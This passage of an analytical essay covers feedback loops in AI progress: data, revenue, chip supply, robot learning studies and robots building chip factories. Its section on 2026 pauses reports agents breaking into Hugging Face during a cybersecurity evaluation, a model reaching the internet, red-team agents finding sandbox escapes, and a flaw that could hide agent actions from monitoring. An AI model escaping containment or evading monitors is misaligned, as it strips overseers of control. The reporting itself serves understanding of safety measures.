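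The approach is harder to use for work that can't be checked automatically. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data would slow down an intelligence explosion but not prevent it. But if data for most jobs were delayed by several years, AI research, where many results are easy to check, could advance well ahead of the rest of the economy.

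Companies that trail the leaders can also train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models, as Denain and Wu mention. This can help a follower catch up, but it doesn't supply the leading company with data that no model has produced yet.

### From revenue to working chips

Better AI can earn more revenue, which pays for more chips, but investors pay for much of the spending before that revenue arrives. Epoch AI cites press reports that Anthropic, near the end of 2025, projected revenue of about $4.5 billion for the year, less than half of its projected $9.7 billion in expenses.

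Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI companies' revenue grows about threefold a year, with Anthropic a notable exception. They also note that investors' expectations set most budgets. This can speed up the loop, because an impressive model can attract money before it has many customers. But the loop can also be fragile, since budgets could shrink if investors lose confidence, even while sales are rising.

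The loop through the whole economy is much weaker so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years. Users also seem to value AI much more than they pay for it, so only part of the benefit comes back to AI companies as money for chips.

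Spending on AI can't grow faster than the economy forever. If it started at 1% of GDP and doubled every year, it would equal GDP in less than seven years. Long before then, further growth would have to come from cheaper computing, better algorithms or a faster-growing economy.

Turning money into computing power also takes time. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025) estimated that AI chips used perhaps 15% of the world's chip-factory capacity. That leaves room for fewer than three doublings before manufacturers need new factories, which take years to build. If AI computing power kept doubling every seven months only by taking over existing capacity, it would use all of that capacity in about 19 months. Better chip designs extend this period, and Redwood Research expected growth in computing power to slow by around 2029.

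Data centres are another source of delay. Cunningham and colleagues cite reporting that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 US projects in the first three months of 2026. Over three years, the cancelled projects were worth $85 billion.

Companies have partly made up for limited chips by training for longer. Epoch AI found that training times for leading language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects them to reach about nine months by around 2027, after which longer runs probably stop making economic sense. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, including a 1.4-fold increase from longer runs, it would grow only about 3.2-fold a year without them. Longer runs also increase the generation time of the software loop.

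Because of these delays, capabilities can keep improving for some time after the supply of chips slows. Redwood Research guessed that the lag might be two to three years. A strong year for AI models is therefore weak evidence that chips won't soon become a bottleneck.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In response, OpenAI stopped several kinds of research. In September, another model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models again.

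| What OpenAI stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|
| Use of frontier models in research when they could run code or use tools with internet access, from July | OpenAI soon restored limited code execution and reviewed other work case by case |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, during the summer | Training resumed after two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August, while OpenAI did smaller training runs and evaluations first |
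| Training and internal use of its most capable models, from 20 September | Both resumed on 1 October, without internet access |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first three measures. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports the restart in October, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company on how long the pause lasted. Anthropic also said in August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

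A secure environment is an input with σ close to zero, because additional chips, money or researchers can't replace it. Without one, a laboratory has to stop training agents, testing them and using them for research. The pauses didn't stop all of OpenAI's research, because it could still do some work that didn't need these models or tools.

OpenAI said the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but didn't publish a total. The September pause lasted 11 days, about 12% of the three months Forethought estimated for training a new leading model. That pause and the two-week summer pause add up to 25 days, but they covered different work, so the next model may not be 25 days late.

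The lasting safeguards could reduce research output more than the pauses. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring requires about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. With a fixed number of chips, monitoring would take about a sixth of the compute for this work, equivalent to losing about 61 days of it a year. The loss would shrink if monitoring needed less compute, and having fewer agents might barely slow a laboratory that is waiting for experiments.

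More capable AI can help remove this bottleneck as well as cause it. Before resuming training in October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including ways to reach the internet, which OpenAI then fixed. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon.

But better agents are better at finding ways out, so an environment that is secure for one model may not be secure for the next. METR and Redwood Research found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's systems during a pilot review, according to The Straits Times. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

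Research delays can also slow the loop by delaying revenue. If a company can't release a model until it has secured the model's training and testing, it earns revenue from that model later and has to wait to buy chips with it. Cunningham and colleagues expect that even minor obstacles to releasing models would slow revenue growth and further scaling.

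## From language models and coding agents to robots

Progress in language models reaches robots by two main routes. Developers can retrain a model that handles text and images so that it outputs robot movements, or a coding agent can write and test the program that controls a robot. New software spreads quickly by either route, but physical trials still take time, and there are far fewer recordings of robot movements than pages of text.

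### How a language model becomes a robot controller

A vision-language model (VLM) takes in images and text and produces text, while a vision-language-action model (VLA) takes the same inputs and produces robot movements. Developers usually build a VLA by taking a trained VLM and training it further on recordings of robots at work, often steered by a person. Each recording pairs the camera images, the robot's position and an instruction, such as "put the plate on the stove", with the movement that came next.

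A VLA works in short cycles. In each one, it converts the latest images and the instruction into tokens, passes them through the layers it inherited from the VLM, and outputs a movement, such as a change in the gripper's position and angle. Google DeepMind's *RT-2* (2023) divided the range of each part of a movement into 256 steps and gave each step its own token, so the same network could output words or movements. Many newer VLAs add a smaller network that produces a short series of movements at once, called an action chunk. The robot can carry out one chunk while the VLA calculates the next.

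The VLM supplies general knowledge that would be expensive to teach with robots. Photographs and text from the web show what a mug looks like and what "the smaller cup" means, so robot recordings mainly have to teach movement. When DeepMind tested both models in unfamiliar situations, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor RT-1, which didn't start from a large VLM.

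Good judgement in text carries over to robots less reliably. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested Claude models on the same everyday situations, both as written descriptions and as simulations in which the models controlled a robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in text, but in the simulations they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The scenarios were designed to provoke failures, so these rates aren't typical.

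Recent VLAs are close to perfect on some standard tests. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) tested ten configurations of four VLA families on the simulated task of placing a book in a caddy, and seven succeeded in all 30 trials. The fastest took 12.8 seconds per trial, compared with 29.0 seconds for the basic version of Physical Intelligence's π0.5, partly because it used longer action chunks. But Yu chose this task because the baseline did best on it. On another task from the same set, two of the models scored 83.3%.

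Robots may eventually not need a separate family of models. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, beat leading VLAs at handling objects. If that holds more widely, each new general model could improve robots as soon as it comes out, without robot training first.

### From motor commands to programs

Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) report in *Claude plays robotics* that how a model controls a robot matters about as much as which model it is. They tested models from Anthropic and other companies on several robots, mostly in simulation.

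| What the model does | Result |
|---|---|
| Chooses each movement of a robot arm | Completes 0% to 5.5% of tasks, depending on the model |
| Writes a program to balance a four-legged robot | The best programs keep it balanced for nearly two seconds |
| Writes a program to stand a humanoid robot up | No model succeeds |
| Supervises a VLA that moves the arm | Far better than direct control, but worse overall than the VLA alone |

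Direct control works badly partly because language models are too slow. A legged robot needs about 83 commands a second, but even without reasoning first, a language model takes 2.5 to 5 seconds to give one, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while the models calculated, so the models would have done even worse in real time. A finished program or a VLA can run at the speed the robot needs.

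Supervision helps on tasks the VLA can't do alone, where the strongest models gave a net improvement. On tasks the VLA could already do, supervision tended to lower its performance. Older models wiped out most of that performance, while the best current ones reduce it only a little.

A coding agent's success also depends on the functions people give it. In *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026), 12 models wrote programs for seven simulated tasks. A high-level function might pick up an object in one step. With low-level functions, the agent has to find the object in the image, choose a grip and calculate the joint angles itself. Success rates fell steadily as the functions became more basic, and no model writing a program in one go matched the 88.5% that experts achieved with the same low-level functions.

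The experts had been able to test and debug their programs. When Fu and colleagues let the agents do this too, agents with low-level functions could match agents with high-level ones. Camera images after each attempt gave worse results than the program's text output alone, but results improved when another model described in words what had changed.

Coding agents have quickly become better at programming real robots. In August 2025, Anthropic had employees who weren't robotics experts program a robot dog, and one team could use Claude Opus 4.1. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, was about 20 times as fast as the fastest human team on the tasks participants had completed. The participants were beginners, and Anthropic still considers robotics far from solved.

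Small models can also do this work, though slowly. In *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent*, Talwar, Nijs and colleagues (2026) used an agent running on a single workstation to stack cups, fit blocks into holes and thread rings onto a rod with a real robot arm. People had written instructions for one example of each task, and the agent had to adapt them to other colours, sizes and shapes. It succeeded in 30 of 45 trials, which took between 3.4 and 67.5 minutes. When Talwar and colleagues rearranged the objects after a success and repeated the task, the agent took about half as long because it could build on its earlier work.

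### ENPIRE and robotics research without supervision

In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) had coding agents do more of the researcher's job. The agents proposed ways to train a robot, tried them on real hardware and kept what worked. Software agents can rerun a failed program immediately, but after a failed robot trial someone normally has to put the objects back and judge what happened. ENPIRE automates both steps before the research begins.

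In this setup stage, agents build three things with some human guidance:

- Safety limits restrict where the robot can move and how hard it can grip. Breaking a movement limit ends the trial.
- An automatic check decides whether a trial succeeded. People record a few minutes of successes and failures, and the agent writes a program that tells them apart. For one task, the program combines the camera image, the height of the gripper and the force on it.
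- A reset program returns the objects to their starting positions, often just before the hardest part of the task, so the robot doesn't spend time practising easy movements.

The agents can't change these programs later, so they can't raise their scores by making the check easier. They then work without human help. An agent reads research papers, chooses a method, edits the training code, runs trials and studies the recordings. It can train a neural network to imitate successful examples, use reinforcement learning, or write the control program directly.

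Xiao and colleagues report success rates of 99% on tasks including pushing a T-shaped block into a marked position (Push-T), inserting pins into 4-millimetre holes, and cutting a zip tie. They also tested seating a graphics card in its socket.

Those rates count successes after up to eight retries. If attempts were independent, a robot that succeeded 40% of the time would complete 99% of tasks within nine attempts. ENPIRE's attempts aren't independent, because the robot continues from the situation its last failure created and can respond to it. Recovery is useful, but the first-attempt success rate matters for a factory that needs every pin to go in the first time.

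Success in simulation also didn't guarantee success on a real robot. Xiao and colleagues gave the Push-T task to Codex with GPT-5.5, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Kimi Code with Kimi K2.6. All three solved it in simulation by writing control programs. The first two reached 95% success in about two hours, and Kimi took twice as long. On the real robot, two of the three failed. Friction and the robot's own movements varied from one trial to the next, so a change that helped once could fail the next time.

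A few ideas produced most of the progress. In one pin-insertion run by a team of agents, the most useful change raised the success rate by 10.8 percentage points by keeping reinforcement learning close to the examples the robot had imitated. Later changes to the training settings and the controller added 0.9 and 1.3 points. What the agents learned also helped with a similar task. Agents given the team's summary of its pin-insertion research reached a high success rate at inserting graphics cards.

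### Eight robots instead of one

The ENPIRE fleet had eight stations, each with two robot arms, a graphics processor and its own coding agent. The agents tested different ideas and shared their code, so a good idea from one station could spread to the others. With eight stations instead of one, the time to solve Push-T fell from about five hours to two, and the time to solve pin insertion fell from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes.

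Eight times the robots therefore made the research on Push-T only 2.5 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, about 31% of the original time must have gone to work that more robots couldn't shorten:

1 ÷ (0.31 + 0.69/8) ≈ 2.5

Even an unlimited number of robots would then make the research at most 1 ÷ 0.31, or about 3.2, times as fast.

This calculation is only an illustration, because Amdahl's law applies to a fixed amount of work divided among the robots, whereas ENPIRE's agents search for a good idea. A larger team may find one sooner by luck or take a different path. The result is also sensitive to rounding. Times of 4.5 and 2.25 hours would put the ceiling at 2.3, and times of 5.5 and 1.75 hours would put it at 4.5.

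A model with no ceiling on the gain fits the two times equally well. If the robots partly duplicate each other's work, as researchers do in Jones's equation, a λ of 0.44 also gives a 2.5-fold gain from eight robots. The two models differ more for larger fleets. With 64 robots, Amdahl's law predicts a gain of about 3.1-fold and Jones's equation about 6.3-fold, so an experiment with more robots could show which model fits better.

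ENPIRE's records of how the agents spent their time suggest that the losses came from robots often waiting for the software. As the fleet grew, each robot was active for a smaller share of the time, while the graphics processors were busier. Robots stood idle while agents read logs, wrote code or waited for the language model, and agents in larger teams spent more time summarising each other's work. Faster agents could help, as could running one agent's trials while another is thinking.

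Getting results faster also used more tokens. The agents' token use per minute grew roughly in proportion to the number of robots up to four, then rose much more steeply at eight. Because token use per minute grew more than eightfold while pin insertion took a little under half as long, each successful result used more than 3.5 times as many tokens with eight robots as with one.

### Learning from failed attempts

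ENPIRE tested complete systems, so it couldn't show which parts an agent needs most. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) changed one part at a time across 631 configurations and about 28,000 simulated trials. Nvidia staff and Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, worked on this study as well as ENPIRE and CaP-X, so the three aren't fully independent.

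In one experiment, agents in ten configurations wrote programs for five tasks, using functions that human experts had prepared, and then revised the programs twice after receiving reports on what happened. The table shows some of the results on object arrangements they hadn't practised with.

| Program written by | Success of first program | Success after two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 77% |
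| Claude Opus 5 (high reasoning) | 41% | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 33% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45% | 46% |
| Human experts | | 82% |

Four of these models started between 41% and 45% but ended between 46% and 81%, so writing a plausible program and working out why it failed seem to be different skills. The models that improved most wrote more new code for the task, while the others mostly rearranged the functions they had received. Small differences in the table mean little, since Opus 5 ended at 74% when it used even more reasoning.

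The best agent's total is close to the human program's, but the two did well on different tasks. Opus 5 succeeded at routing a cable 76% of the time, compared with 47% for the human program. It succeeded at packing syringes 45% of the time, compared with 90% for the human program. A 150-millimetre syringe had to pass through a 55-millimetre opening, so the robot had to turn it upright first. In runs without the experts' functions, 17 of the 19 first programs that agents wrote themselves carried or released the syringe lying flat.

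Astra's small gain conflicts with the studies in which it beat leading VLAs. The tests differ in their tasks and in how the model controls the robot, so both results could be right, and a ranking from one robotics benchmark may not apply to another.

Feedback helped most when it matched the decisions in the program. Starting from programs that worked 3% of the time, agents raised success to 25% with a report on each whole trial, 36% with a report on each movement, and 52% with a report on each meaningful step, such as locating the wrench or gripping it. When a robot missed a hook, for example, the cause could be an earlier error in estimating where the wrench's ring was, but an agent that received only the final result kept adjusting the last movement.

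Agents also did better when the feedback gave the wrench's position relative to the gripper than when it gave both positions in room coordinates, although either version contained enough information to calculate the other. People designed this feedback, so part of the agents' improvement still came from human knowledge. An agent that wrote one program without the added help solved only 7.3% of the cases a human program could solve. With better feedback, experts' functions and stronger models, all but 4.1% were solvable.

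Simulated practice was also expensive. Chen and colleagues put the computing cost at $70,000, mainly for running the simulations, plus $36,500 for the language models.

### Choosing which version to keep

Even when training produces a good controller, an automated researcher has to recognise it. Yu built a system in which agents train VLAs, measure the results and decide which version to keep. In a test on eight saved versions from one training run, five simulated tasks were used to choose a version and five others to judge the choice.

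| Method of choosing | Success on the other five tasks |
|---|---|
| Take the last version | 60.0% |
| Choose at random which versions to test, then keep the best | 54.4% |
| Yu's system, depending on its rule | 50.0% to 53.9% |

The simplest human rule, taking the last version, beat the system without any testing. The system measured carefully, but the versions that did best on the first five tasks weren't the best on the others, so it chose worse ones. The rule suited this training run, which kept improving until the end. In a run that got worse towards the end, it could pick a bad version.

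Chance also makes robot results look better than they are. In another of Yu's experiments, one version scored 63% in 100 trials and became the best on record, but over 1,200 trials it succeeded only 56.5% of the time. Yu calculated that picking the highest of 27 such scores would overstate the true success rate by 9.8 points on average. Under its strictest rule, the system almost never replaced a version with one that wasn't better. Yu therefore claims that the system can run unattended without making many such errors, but not that it chooses better than a person.

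### What stays slow in the physical world

Reliable comparisons take a lot of robot time. Telling a 55% success rate from a 60% one with reasonable confidence takes about 1,500 trials of each version. If a trial and its reset take one minute, a single robot needs about 51 hours. Ten robots could do it in about five hours, but someone would have to buy and maintain them, and the comparison would have to allow for small differences between the robots.

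Wear and damage make robot experiments more expensive. Unlike a crashed program, which can restart unharmed, a robot that pushes a misaligned pin too hard can damage the pin, the socket or itself. ENPIRE limits the grip force so that the robot usually stalls safely when an attempt goes wrong. Such limits can slow learning when a task needs more force or speed than they allow.

Resets are easier to automate for some tasks than others. A robot can pull out a pin and try again, but it can't uncut a zip tie, so someone has to supply new ones. Objects also end up in places the robot can't reach. In the trials with children's toys, people put back cups that fell off the table.

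Touch is a harder problem because cameras don't show how firmly a robot is holding something. ENPIRE's agents used the force on the gripper's motor as a rough substitute and found it crucial for detecting when an object slipped. VLAs that learn mostly from images have less of this information, and web data can't supply it.

Better AI can reduce some of these delays. ENPIRE automated the resetting and checking that people used to do by hand, and improved learning methods could cut the number of trials a robot needs. But better software can't do much to shorten the time a block takes to slide across a table or a manufacturer takes to deliver another arm.

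### The gap in robot data

In *Good old-fashioned engineering can close the 100,000-year "data gap" in robotics* (2025), Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. Robots have nothing close to that much experience to learn from. He argues that engineers should use conventional methods to make robots useful now, so that the robots can collect data while they work.

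The robotics company Generalist AI said in November 2025 that it had collected 270,000 hours of data on handling objects and was adding 10,000 hours a week. That total is about 31 years of continuous activity, or roughly 1/3,200 of Goldberg's figure. Reaching his figure would take nearly 1,700 years at a constant 10,000 hours a week, or about 12 years if the total doubled every year.

Reading time and robot time aren't equivalent, so these dates aren't forecasts. A VLA starts with much of what its VLM learned from text and images, so it may need far less experience of its own. But ten thousand hours of folding the same shirt would teach a robot little about kitchens.

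The case for optimism is that robot learning seems to follow scaling laws, meaning that errors fall predictably as data increase. A typical scaling law has the form:

error = a × D^(−b)

D is the amount of data, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If b were 0.3, halving the error would take ten times as much data, and cutting it from 20% to 5% would take a hundred times as much. A company could work out in advance what a more reliable robot would cost, which makes it easier to raise money for data collection, although each improvement costs far more than the last.

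*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin and colleagues, 2024) found roughly this pattern as the number of places and objects in the data increased. Adding new places and objects helped much more than repeating demonstrations with the same ones. In one afternoon, four people collected enough data for a robot to succeed about 90% of the time at two tasks in places it had never worked in. This suggests a robot could learn a narrow task with far less data than Goldberg's comparison implies, though a general-purpose robot would have to learn thousands of tasks.

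Generalist AI reported a scaling law for its much larger dataset too. The result is encouraging, but the company has a commercial interest in selling robots, and the result mainly measures how well a model predicts the next movement in a recording. Small prediction errors can still add up over a long task, much as they do for software agents.

### Simulation and human video

Simulation can replace some robot time with computing power. In 2025, Nvidia generated 780,000 simulated examples for its GR00T N1 robot model in 11 hours, the equivalent of 6,500 hours of human demonstrations. That is about 590 times as fast as recording them with one robot. Combining the simulated examples with real ones improved the model's performance by 40% over using real data alone. With enough chips, simulated data could grow much faster than the number of robots, although generating it would take computing power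 that language models also need.

The benefit depends on how closely the simulation matches reality. Simulators model movement through empty space well but are less accurate for friction, soft materials and contact between objects, which are common in manual work. ENPIRE's Push-T result is a reason for caution, because pushing a block across a table looks simple to simulate. Chen and colleagues didn't test their programs on real robots, so the near-human success rates in their study could also drop outside the simulator.

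Coding agents offer a way to narrow this gap. In *RAPID* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026), an agent watches a single human demonstration, reconstructs the scene in simulation and creates variations of it. The agent then writes a program and revises it until it works across those variations. The program describes movements by their effect on objects, such as flipping a box against a wall, and calculates the exact path for each new scene. Liu and colleagues also ran the programs for all eight main tasks on a real robot arm. The agent can make its mistakes in simulation, but each new task still requires a human demonstration.

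Video of people at work is another large source of data. *EgoScale* (2026) trained a VLA on 20,854 hours of first-person video with labelled hand movements. Prediction error fell steadily as the amount of video grew, and models with lower error also did better on real robots. The training raised the average success rate of a robot with a humanlike hand by 54% compared with a model that skipped it.

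People can record such video during ordinary work, so the supply doesn't depend on the number of robots. But a simple gripper can't copy everything five fingers do, and a camera doesn't record how hard the fingers press. Robots still need some practice with their own hands to learn that.

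## From robots back to chips, laboratories and data

So far, AI has improved robots far more than robots have improved AI. Robots could speed up AI by building chip factories and data centres, running physical experiments, and recording their work as training data. The first of these could eventually have a very strong effect, but it is also the slowest.

### The chip-production loop

If robots could do all the work of making chips, from mining the materials to building and running the factories, then doubling the number of robots could double the rate at which they build more robots and factories. Forethought bases its case for a chip-production loop on this argument. A second factory is no harder to build than the first, whereas in software research each improvement tends to make the next one harder to find. Output would therefore grow exponentially even without new ideas, and any improvement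 in the robots would speed up that growth.

Forethought estimates the chance that this loop would sustain acceleration by itself at very roughly 80%, higher than for software or chip design alone. It puts the chance for all three loops together at about 90%. These estimates leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

The argument also requires full automation. Suppose robots do 90% of the work, a fixed number of people do the rest, and tasks combine multiplicatively. Doubling the robots then raises output by only 87%, so growth gradually slows unless technology improves.

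### How fast an automated economy could double

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimated the speed of such a loop from US government data on what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore used to make aluminium. Binder assumed that robots and computers replace all workers, then used a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow. At that rate, physical output would double roughly every year.

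Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four fifths of what it produces, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would also be pointless without workers to staff them. Binder calculates that an automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months.

Robots could also pay for themselves quickly. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot works around the clock, replacing labour that costs $30 an hour, so it earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. At 40 useful hours a week, it would take 25 weeks, and longer once electricity, repairs and computing are paid for. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses similar reasoning to suggest that the robot population could double in months. But factories take time to open, and the paper notes that if outside investors rushed in, growth would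 at first depend on how fast manufacturers could build robots.

A simple equation shows the effect of construction time. Suppose factories produce enough to double their own number in 12 months if new ones open at once. If each new factory instead takes T years to build, the growth rate g satisfies:

g = 0.693 × e^(−g × T)

| Construction time | Time for the number of factories to double |
|---|---|
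| None | 12 months |
| 9 months | 17 months |
| 19 months | 22 months |
| 38 months | 29 months |

Delays slow the loop but don't stop it. Binder finds that the economy would still double in well under two years, even after allowing for construction delays.

Binder's method is conservative in assuming the production methods of 2017 and no new technology, but it also assumes, much less conservatively, that AI can do all the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost. Binder says current systems aren't close to that. The estimate therefore describes growth after a breakthrough and doesn't cover when the breakthrough will come.

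Even then, growth would start slowly. In Binder's simulation of the transition, economic output takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. Meanwhile, investors competing for machinery and construction workers drive up the prices of physical goods.

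A doubling every year would be slower than the recent growth in the stock of AI chips, which has doubled about every seven months with people doing most of the physical work. But the capacity of existing chip factories will limit that growth, whereas the robot loop could keep adding new factories.

### Materials, energy and the last human tasks

A common objection is that raw materials and energy would become scarce and expensive. Forethought replies that innovation has historically more than made up for scarcer materials. Binder adds that mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so if the same minerals cost ten times as much to extract, total costs would rise by about 9%.

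That answers the objection about cost better than the one about time. If the economy doubles every year, the supply of copper or lithium has to grow almost as fast, and a low share of costs doesn't show how quickly companies can open mines. Binder expects only oil to run truly short. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

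People might also have to keep doing some tasks. Binder argues that if they still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before requiring more workers, because people could move from the other 19 tasks to that one. This is the weak-link ceiling described earlier for σ near zero, and it too assumes that people can do whatever work remains.

Regulation could hold back construction too. Binder thinks it would only delay the expansion, because any country that allowed robots would become much richer than its neighbours. That prediction is a political forecast and doesn't follow from the industry data. In the US, local opposition has already stopped some data centres, and more robots wouldn't remove that obstacle.

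Much shorter doubling times are physically possible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that duckweed, a small floating plant, can double its mass in less than 48 hours. But duckweed assembles itself from water, air and dissolved nutrients, while a chip factory needs thousands of specialised parts, so we can infer little from it about what robots could achieve with known technology.

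### Robot output and prices

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated how many robots manufacturers made in 2025 and how quickly output had grown since 2022.

| Type | Robots made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | About 3.5 years |
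| Drones | 16 million | About 2.7 years |

Humanoid production has continued to grow quickly, though nobody knows exactly how many robots are being made. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists two worldwide counts for the first half of 2026, 19,100 and more than 22,000, along with a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000. The research company IDC counted nearly 25,000 worldwide, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). The highest figure, over 40,000 for China, comes from the head of an industry body quoted in 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026). Even the lowest count exceeds Denain and Rivière's estimate for all of 2025.

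Prices are already within the range that Binder assumes. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell a full-size one for $20,000. AgiBot, the largest producer, took in close to $300 million in the first half of 2026 and shipped 9,700 humanoids, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That is at most about $31,000 per robot, since some revenue may come from other products and services.

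These robots can't yet do most of the work that would make the low price matter. Denain and Rivière say customers mostly buy humanoids for research or marketing. Robotic arms have done productive factory work for decades, and their output has the longest doubling time in the table.

*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) distinguishes direct growth, in which ordinary companies make more robots, from replicative growth, in which robots reproduce themselves. Without this distinction, a forecaster could mistake a growing market for a feedback loop. For example, humanoids could equal people in number by 2050 if their population grew by 73.5% a year, doubling about every 15 months. Conventional factories could in principle achieve that growth without robots building robots.

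Labour in final assembly isn't the main limit on robot production. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with around 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. If one robot could replace one person, less than 2% of a year's output would be enough to replace all these workers. Replicative growth would therefore have to come mainly from automating the production of components, materials and machine tools.

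The scarcest components are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. Current reducer production would support about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the 2025 output. If humanoid output doubles every six months, manufacturers would reach that limit in about two and a half years. If robots suddenly became much more useful at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Their forecast assumes human workers and managers throughout.

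### Chip factories

A new chip factory takes about 19 months to build in Taiwan and 38 in the US, according to the engineering company Exyte (cited in *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*, Tom's Hardware). Exyte blames slow permits and the lack of round-the-clock construction in the US. Robots could reduce the delay by working at night, but they couldn't speed up the permits.

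Completed projects took similar times. Tom's Hardware's *US chip fab construction is among the slowest in the world* gives average construction times of 918 days in the US, 675 in China and 642 in Taiwan for factories of the 2010s. The chip maker TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in 2020. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, July 2026) reported that the factory was still increasing production. TSMC planned to start moving equipment into the second factory in late 2026 and into the third in September 2027.

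TSMC expects its first three Arizona factories to create 6,000 direct jobs and tens of thousands more in construction and at suppliers. The $65 billion investment comes to about $11 million per direct job. Robots that replaced the 6,000 employees would save wages, but they wouldn't produce the expensive machines that fill the factories. To close the loop from robots back to chips, robots would have to do the suppliers' work too.

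Robots could help sooner by doing jobs that chip makers can't fill. The US industry could be short as many as 157,000 skilled workers by 2030, which threatens to delay new factories, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chip worker shortage puts U.S. semiconductor boom on the brink* (2026). Nearly three quarters of the employers surveyed already had serious difficulty hiring engineers, so robots that did technicians' work would relieve only part of the shortage, though AI might help with the engineering.

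Chip makers have started to prepare for this. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron are trying to run factories without people, and are developing a common standard for charging robots (Uko, 2026, *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging*). In September 2026, Samsung set up a permanent team to develop robots for its chip plants. The team's likely first target is equipment maintenance, which contractors and engineers still do, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants*. A chip plant is easier for a robot to work in than a home because it has fixed routes and known equipment. But maintenance procedures differ from machine to machine, so Samsung first has to standardise them.

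GlobalFoundries, a US chip maker, uses Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, for inspections. The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics takes Atlas into chip factories in partnership with GlobalFoundries* (2026) reports that two Spots completed more than 90,000 inspections at the company's Singapore plants between April and November 2026. That is roughly 200 a day for each robot. The inspections help prevent breakdowns, so they can raise output a little without a new factory. GlobalFoundries plans to test the humanoid robot Atlas on site from early 2027, but it has yet to work out which manufacturing tasks Atlas could do.

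### Robots in the laboratory

Robots could also speed up the research that improves chips. Forethought assumed that thinking accounts for 60% of the inputs to chip research. If that is right and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between thinking and physical work is 0.5, even unlimited AI thinking would raise research output only 2.5-fold. If robots then doubled the amount of physical work, the limit would rise to fivefold.

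The network model, in which tasks can replace each other more easily, also gives physical research a large role. Chip research has a weight of 5, so automating the remaining 40% of it would add as much as 2 to a total that only needs to exceed 1. Robots couldn't supply all of that 40%, because it includes equipment and materials as well as manual work.

ENPIRE, the system in which coding agents design experiments for real robots, shows that such a laboratory can work for some problems. But its research improves robots, not chips or language models.

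Chip experiments are harder to automate because a quick test often can't show whether an idea works. Laboratory robots could shorten the early stages, when researchers try out materials or process settings, but a promising sample still has to become a reliable product. AI could speed up chip development by choosing better experiments as well as running more of them.

### Training data from robots at work

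A large fleet could quickly close the gap in robot data. The table shows how long robots would take to match the 100,000 years of reading in Goldberg's comparison if each did 2,000 hours of useful work a year.

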